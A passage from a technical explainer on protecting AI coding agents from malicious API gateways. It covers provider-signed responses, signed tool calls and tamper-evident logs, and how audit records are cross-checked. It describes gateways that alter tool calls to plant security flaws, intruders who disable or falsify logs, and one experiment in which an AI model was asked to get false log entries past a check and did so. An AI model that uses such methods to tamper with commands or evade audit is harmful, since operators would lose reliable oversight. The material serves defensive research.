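| Rewrites the explanation beside the call | Nothing, because the signature doesn't cover the text | The agent runs the login tests |

### Missing signatures and signed requests

The shim can reject an unsigned response only if it already has a record that the provider signs all its responses. Otherwise a gateway could remove the signature, and the shim would treat the response as one the provider never signed. An installer that checks PyPI's attestations only when they are present has the same weakness.

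The shim therefore stores the provider's signing policy and public key in advance. It can fetch them directly from the provider's website. If all its traffic has to go through the gateway, they can come with the shim's own signed installation files, as long as the gateway's operator doesn't supply those files. The gateway can still refuse to forward a response, but the developer will notice that.

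The shim also signs each request with its own key, and the provider checks this signature before passing the request to the model. This stops a changed request before it reaches the model. Without the signature, the shim would detect the change only after receiving the signed response, which includes the request's hash. To check the signature, the provider needs each customer's public key, which could be awkward for people who use a router because they have no account with the provider.

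An optional layer encrypts messages between the shim and the provider's signing program, except for the fields needed for routing. Turning this on would stop a company from filtering traffic at its gateway, as AEGIS would. With signatures alone, the gateway's guardrails can still read everything.

### How well it worked

To test sign-c, Luo and colleagues built a malicious gateway that altered tool calls so that an agent's code still passed its public tests but contained a security flaw. They used five models and ran the signing program themselves on new-api, a popular open-source gateway. The table compares the signature check with three detectors that look for suspicious content, using 353 altered answers to programming problems and 58 altered bug fixes for Django, a web framework.

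| Check | Caught on programming problems | Caught on Django bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 30% | 9% |
| Classifier for malicious instructions | 2% | 9% |
| Fixed policy rules | 0% | 0% |

The detectors did badly because the altered code was valid and looked plausible. The researchers set them to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless answers. Flagging answers at random at that rate would catch about 5% of the altered ones, more than the 2% the classifier caught.

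Any change to a signed field changes the hash, so the signature's perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The number of false rejections is more informative, because the scheme could easily have been too strict for real gateways. The shim rejected none of 694 unaltered responses, which is statistically compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%.

However, only the field order and spacing had been changed in those responses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test gateways that reassemble streamed responses or translate between providers' formats. Translating formats is a basic function of LiteLLM, so sign-c still has to be shown to work on translated responses before companies can rely on it.

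The median added delay was 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of a typical 17.8-second response. It would be about 0.3% of a one-second response, still too small for a developer to notice.

In a separate test on general office and travel tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c reduced the attack's success rate from 74.6% to zero, while four other defences left it between 46% and 53%. With sign-c, the agent completed 80.9% of its tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% without an attack. Signing prevents the agent from carrying out the attacker's version of a task, but it doesn't guarantee that the original task gets done.

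### What a gateway can still do

If providers had signed their responses, a shim could have blocked the altered commands that nine routers returned in Liu and colleagues' study. Signing would not have stopped the 17 routers that used planted AWS keys, because a gateway can copy a key without changing anything.

A dishonest gateway can also misreport token counts or rewrite the model's explanation. A developer who acts on the explanation, for instance by typing in a command it recommends, gets no protection. Some agents also run code that appears in the text of a response, and Luo and colleagues say the signed form would have to include that text for those agents.

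A tool call refers to its tool by name, so even a genuine call to "run tests" can do the wrong thing if somebody changes the tool before the agent uses it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes a signed credential for each tool's description. The agent's software keeps the descriptions and credentials that the model saw, and the gateway rejects a call whose credential no longer matches.

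Signing requests can also interfere with an honest gateway's edits. As with AEGIS, the bank's guardrail could still block a request, but if it removed an account number after the shim signed the request, the provider would reject the edited version.

### Hostile code beside the checker

Luo and colleagues leave malicious agent software out of their scope, but the LiteLLM releases of March and October show how such software could get into an agent. A malicious dependency inside the agent can change a command after the shim has approved it. It can also run its own commands without a tool call, so the shim has nothing to check.

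If the shim runs under the same user account as the agent, the hostile code may be able to replace the shim or its stored copy of the provider's public key. The code could also sign false requests with the shim's private key. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, so starting a Python shim installed in the same environment would also have run the malware.

The checker is also one more package to trust. *llm_sign* is an open-source package for signing and checking responses, and its PyPI page shows that the maintainer uploaded version 0.1.1 without trusted publishing. Someone who stole the maintainer's password or token could publish a checker that accepts every response, though the lack of trusted publishing doesn't mean anything is wrong with the package.

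Running the shim under a separate account or on another machine would protect its keys, but it wouldn't stop hostile code in the agent from acting after the check. Liu and colleagues' policy gate has the same weakness, as does any guardrail that runs on the developer's computer. To prevent this, the program that carries out commands would have to be separate from the agent and check the signatures itself. The agent could then request commands but couldn't run any that the provider hadn't signed. This would be a bigger change than sign-c, which is designed to work with existing agents.

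### Whether any provider signs

The large providers did not offer such signatures as of autumn 2026. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock in September. Anthropic signed its models' reasoning, and Google signed reasoning and tool calls, but these signatures were for the providers' own use. An application sent the signed material back with its next request, and the provider checked it then. OpenAI and Bedrock did not sign individual calls.

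Google's check might reveal an altered tool call when the application sends it back, but the agent could already have run it by then. A dishonest gateway could also restore the original call before forwarding it to Google. Customers need to be able to check the signature themselves before the agent acts.

Some smaller services do provide signatures to their customers. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* says that its EigenAI service signs every response, covering the network, model, prompt and output. The service joins these without separators, so the signature doesn't establish where the prompt ends and the output begins. This matters little to customers who know what they asked, but it could mislead an outsider who sees the exchange later. The *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), a proposal from another small vendor, says that its signed tool calls were already in production use in June.

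Organisations that run their own models can also sign responses. The page for llm_sign describes an integration with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The integration signs with the private key that already protects the server's web connections, so customers can check the signature using ordinary web certificates. But it covers only responses that arrive all at once, and coding agents often receive theirs in pieces.

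### Competing designs

There is no agreed standard for signing responses. The most detailed candidate is *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 7 August. Internet-Drafts are working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. This one expires in February 2027 unless Flores renews it. In the draft, Flores reports knowing of no provider that signs its responses.

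Flores borrows more from email than Luo and colleagues do. Besides signing responses, a provider would publish a list of the addresses allowed to serve its models and state whether it signs everything. The signature would include the model's name. A router that secretly substituted a cheaper model would have to remove the signature or pass on one with the cheaper model's name, and the customer could detect either.

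The design is still changing quickly. A version from four days earlier, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), required clients to reject any response that came through an unlisted address, even if its signature was valid. Flores reversed this rule because it gave routers no reason to pass signatures on.

The draft's two ready-made formats for streamed responses cover the text but not the arguments of tool calls, which is an important gap for coding agents. They would protect the explanation that a developer reads but not the command that the agent runs, the opposite of sign-c. A provider could publish a format that covers both. Flores also signs the exact content without first converting it to a standard form, so an honest gateway that reformats a response would invalidate the signature.

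*AEX* (Guan, 2026) offers a better method for gateways that need to edit responses. A trusted gateway signs a receipt for each change, and the client follows the receipts from the provider's original to the version it received. The bank's guardrail could remove account numbers this way without causing the client to reject the response. But if an intruder took over the gateway and could use its signing key, they could sign receipts for their own changes. Something similar happened in October, when LiteLLM's pipeline signed an attacker's malicious release.

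For streamed responses, Guan links the pieces together with hashes:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is a hash of piece *i* together with its number, and ‖ means joining two values. Each value depends on all the pieces before it, so removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value that the provider signs. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, so that a client can verify the start of a response before the rest arrives. If a gateway has edited the stream, the client has to wait for the end. Guan has tested a prototype only in local simulations.

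Guan and Flores warn that a valid signature doesn't prove which model ran. A provider could sign a false model name or add hidden instructions to a request. The signature would at least give customers evidence of what the provider claimed.

### Reasons for and against adoption

The idea of signing responses predates the current worry about agents. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) proposed that OpenAI sign copies of its chatbot's answers to show which model wrote them and when. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that third-party routers couldn't alter it.

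Signing seems to require little directly from a provider. Luo and colleagues estimate that a provider would need a single pair of keys, plus one signature per response, and could start without waiting for its competitors. Signing would also help a provider show that an altered or substituted answer didn't come from its model.

The large providers don't sign their responses, although the blogger meawoppl (2026), in *Sign Your Outputs*, calls it an afternoon's work. He suspects that providers fear losing sales. For example, a customer could pass on a signed legal analysis, and the recipients could trust it without paying for another request. This explanation is a guess, and it applies poorly to coding agents, because a signed instruction to run one customer's tests would be useful to hardly anyone else.

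Setting up signing would also take a large provider longer than an afternoon. It would have to protect signing keys across many servers, replace them safely, and support gateways that translate its responses. It would also be giving customers lasting proof of its models' mistakes, which they could use in a dispute. These are my own reasons for caution, not ones the providers have given.

Ansari thinks that if a regulator required signing, other providers could adopt the kind Anthropic or Google already uses within 6 to 12 months. But signatures that outsiders can check would need to be specified further, and a second reviewer of Ansari's ratings was more cautious than Ansari about how ready this kind of signing is.

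Providers could reply that customers who want unaltered responses should connect to them directly. That is reasonable advice for someone using a cheap router, but less convincing for companies that need a gateway to manage budgets and logs, especially since Anthropic recommends that they run Claude Code through one.

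## Keeping records that the gateway cannot rewrite

The large providers don't yet sign responses for their customers, so an overseer who suspects a gateway usually has to work from logs. Entries in the gateway's own log can be wrong in three ways:

- **Changed.** The gateway recorded an event correctly, and somebody edited or deleted the entry later, as LiteLLM's attacker did with the pipeline's run records in October.
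- **Missing.** The event happened, but the gateway never recorded it.
- **False.** The gateway recorded something that didn't happen, or described it wrongly.

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that later changes can be detected. It works well against changed entries but can't do much about the other two problems.

### Hash chains

Suppose a gateway records four events one morning:

1. An agent asks a model to fix a test.
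2. A guardrail blocks a request that contains an account number.
3. An administrator turns the guardrail off.
4. The agent sends another request.

Call these entries e₁ to e₄. The gateway can link them in a hash chain, like the one Guan proposed for the pieces of a streamed response. It computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

As before, H computes a hash and ‖ joins two values. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀, and ends at h₄, the head of the log, which depends on all four entries.

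If an intruder changes e₃ to "an administrator viewed the settings", anyone who recomputes the chain will get a different h₃ and find the change. The intruder can avoid this by also recalculating h₃ and h₄. The chain is then consistent but ends in a different head, so only somebody who saved the original h₄ will notice. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges this limit and describes a system for controlling what agents may do, which lets operators copy the head to outside storage. If the gateway sends out its head every ten minutes, an intruder can still rewrite up to ten minutes of entries unnoticed.

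The storage should also have a different administrator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when one organisation runs both the system and its append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

Another option is to include a secret key in each hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this method detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge log entries. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key, which an intruder on a gateway server could probably read. An older design by Schneier and Kelsey replaces the key after each entry and erases the old one. As *NovaFabric* (2026) explains, this protects entries written before a break-in, even if the attacker then controls the machine.

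### Merkle trees

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every hash after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by hashing the entries in pairs. With four entries, the same number as in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, it looks like this:

L₁ = H(e₁), L₂ = H(e₂), L₃ = H(e₃), L₄ = H(e₄)

P = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), Q = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

R = H(P ‖ Q)

Suppose an auditor has saved the head, R, and wants to know whether the log still contains e₃. The gateway supplies e₃, L₄ and P. The auditor hashes e₃ to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get Q, combines P with Q, and checks that the result is R. This is a proof of inclusion. An intruder who has altered e₃ can't find values of L₄ and P that produce R.

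A proof of consistency shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the head, P, when the log held two entries. The gateway now presents a new head, R, and supplies Q, and the auditor checks that H(P ‖ Q) equals R. If it does, the first two entries haven't changed.

A proof of inclusion needs about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or 14 for 10,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree-based log of this kind in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, and *Right to History* (2026) reports that that log's proofs are 3 kilobytes for 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use for encryption, also uses Merkle trees.

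A dishonest gateway could keep two logs and show a different head to each auditor. Xie and colleagues therefore require that honest readers never accept different contents at the same position. Auditors can check this by comparing the heads they have received.

### Why a second record is necessary

The hashes and proofs cover only the entries that the gateway wrote. An intruder who already controls the gateway can turn off the guardrail without recording the change. The log then has three entries instead of four, but every hash is correct and every proof succeeds.

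| What happened to the entry about the guardrail | What a hash chain or Merkle tree reveals |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed or deleted it after an outsider saved the head | The change |
| The gateway never wrote it | Nothing |
| The gateway wrote a false version | Nothing |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log for agents but states that completeness is not one of its goals. Crosby and Wallach likewise promise to protect only events from before the logger became untrustworthy, and note that nobody knows when that happens.

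To detect requests that a gateway leaves out of its log, an overseer needs a record that the gateway doesn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better cryptography can't replace such a record. Applied to a gateway, its argument compares two possible histories. In the first, the gateway sent only the requests in its log. In the second, it also sent a forbidden request and didn't log it. The log is identical in both, so a check that reads only the log must give the same verdict, and a verdict of "nothing is wrong" would be false in the second.

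Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on agents by falsifying the records kept by the harness, the program that runs an agent and logs what it did. They made one harness omit a model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain passed as valid all 28 times, but a separate ledger of traffic between the harness and the model exposed every alteration. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

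Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. Without it, an AI model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones.

The ledger's proxy sat where a gateway normally sits, and the researchers assumed it was trustworthy. If the gateway itself may be compromised, the records that can expose it are those kept by the application and the provider. The application's record also has to be independent of the gateway, because if the application and the gateway run the same malicious version of LiteLLM, the attacker may be able to falsify the records of both.

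### Comparing the application, the gateway and the provider

Suppose a company's applications and its gateway each record 10,000 requests in a day, but the provider bills for 10,012. The matching records don't prove that the provider's billing is wrong, because an intruder could have sent 12 requests from the gateway and left them out of its log. A thief with a stolen provider key could also have caused the gap by sending requests directly to the provider. Or an uncompromised gateway could have retried 12 requests after a delay, and the provider could have completed and charged for both attempts.

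To find out, the company needs a list of the individual requests. If each of the 12 repeats a request from a few seconds earlier, they are probably retries. If they match nothing in the applications' records, the company should revoke the key.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose the gateway answered 30 of the 10,000 requests from its cache, so only 9,970 reached the provider. A bill for 10,012 requests would then include 42 unexplained ones instead of 12.

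All three records show exactly 10,000 requests for Tuesday. In response to one request, the model told an agent to run the tests in the login folder, and the gateway changed this to the billing folder. The request counts still match because the gateway altered a response without adding or removing one, and even the token counts could match.

Hashes from both ends would reveal the change. The application hashes what it sent and received, and the provider does the same:

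| Record | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Application | H("fix the login bug") | H("run tests in billing folder") |
| Provider | H("fix the login bug") | H("run tests in login folder") |

The request hashes match and the response hashes differ, so the response changed after it left the provider, unless one of the two records is false. The gateway's log can't show which happened, because the gateway could have recorded either version of the response. Two SHA-256 hashes take up 64 bytes, so a day of hashes for the applications would take up only 640 kilobytes.

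If a provider doesn't publish hashes, a customer can retrieve the provider's stored copies and hash them. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte. This comparison happens after the agent has acted, whereas sign-c would have stopped the altered command before it ran. The log that Liu and colleagues tested on routers supplies only the application's side of the comparison.

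### False alarms

Honest gateways also cause mismatches:

| Cause | What the overseer sees | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | More requests at the provider | Give every attempt the same request number, and look for repeats |
| Caching | Fewer requests at the provider | Match the cached answer's hash to an earlier response from the provider |
| Format conversion | Different hashes for the same content | Hash a standard form of the tool calls, as sign-c does |
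| A guardrail that removes text | Different request hashes | Repeat the edit outside the gateway, and compare the results |

The overseer shouldn't accept the gateway's own explanation without such a check, because an intruder could label stolen requests as retries or an invented answer as a cached one.

Tuning the comparison takes work. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the check still flagged 37 of 115 genuine records, even with the exceptions they had named beforehand. Adding exceptions after seeing the records cut this to one. But attackers can exploit exceptions. When the researchers gave an AI model the rules and asked it to get false entries past them, it succeeded 35 times by reusing genuine sentences, because the check accepted any sentence that appeared in the ledger. After the researchers changed one line so that each sentence counted only once, the model failed in all 50 further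 attempts.

### What providers keep

Customers can get request or token totals from the provider's usage reports and bills. OpenAI also offers an audit log of administrative events, such as somebody creating a key. These records could help explain Monday's 12 extra requests, but they don't contain the text needed to find Tuesday's altered command.

Providers keep some text, but often for their own purposes. The table is based on OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which covers the company's most capable models.

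| Record | How long the provider keeps it | Under zero-retention terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Normally up to 30 days | Leave out customers' text, with some exceptions |
| Responses from OpenAI's Responses interface | At least 30 days by default | OpenAI doesn't store them |
| Prompts and outputs of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | 30 days, under the policy of 9 June 2026 | Anthropic still keeps them |

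OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs to enforce its usage policies, and Anthropic keeps its copies for safety reviews, so customers shouldn't count on getting either during an investigation. Stored responses are more useful because customers can fetch them. However, a setting in the request controls whether the response is stored, and a compromised gateway could switch it off. The company should treat an unexpected gap in the stored responses as a warning. It should also fetch them directly from the provider, with a key that the gateway doesn't have.

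Zero-retention terms protect privacy, but they can remove the only independent copy of a conversation. OpenAI began offering them for its most advanced models in August, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing over such policies, so more customers may lose that copy.

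A company can keep the second record itself. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 23 November 2026) reported that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. OpenAI requires storage under the customer's control for one version of its zero-retention service. Such a copy would be good evidence if the provider wrote it directly to storage the gateway couldn't reach, but if the gateway delivered the copy, it could falsify that too.

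A company that can't keep the text for privacy reasons could keep just the hashes. Similarly, aiAuthZ erases old contents but leaves the chain of hashes intact. With only the hashes, the company could tell that a response had changed, but not what it originally said.

### When the logs stop

An empty log might mean that there were no requests, that the disk is full or that an intruder has turned off logging. To detect the last two, a company can send a test request through the gateway every minute and raise an alarm if no entry reaches the separate log store. The tests should look like ordinary requests, because otherwise an intruder could log only the tests.

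The company also has to decide whether the gateway should keep working when logging fails. If it continues, an attacker can disable the log and then act unobserved. If it stops, every fault in the log store interrupts the company's work, and an attacker who can't get into the gateway could still shut it down by attacking the store. If the store works 99.9% of the time, stopping whenever it fails would shut the gateway down for about 43 minutes a month.

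To stop reliably when logging fails, the gateway must record each request before forwarding it. LiteLLM sends out its logs afterward, so its operators would have to change this. The delay needn't be long, since Agent Flight Recorder aims for less than a millisecond per event. But a compromised gateway can keep forwarding requests despite a rule to stop, so something outside it has to enforce the rule. In 84 of Dai and colleagues' runs, the agent could reach the network only through the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. An agent in that position can't carry on if the logger fails.

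A bank that does not want to shut everything down while the log is down could let its assistant keep answering questions but hold any tool call that moves money. This limits the disruption, although the bank would have less evidence about the conversations that continued.

### What EU law requires

The logging requirement for high-risk systems in Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Many coding agents may never fall into either group.

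artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* does not require logs to be protected against tampering. The Act's general cybersecurity rules might cover them, but a company could meet Article 12 with an ordinary log that its gateway writes and stores. Zhao also notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps, but according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published.

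Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the same minimum for the companies that supply these systems. Many of the providers' copies last only 30 days, so a company that first suspects its gateway in the third month may still have the log that the law requires but nothing to check it against. To avoid this, it would need to compare the records within the first 30 days, or save the provider's copies or their hashes somewhere the gateway can't reach.
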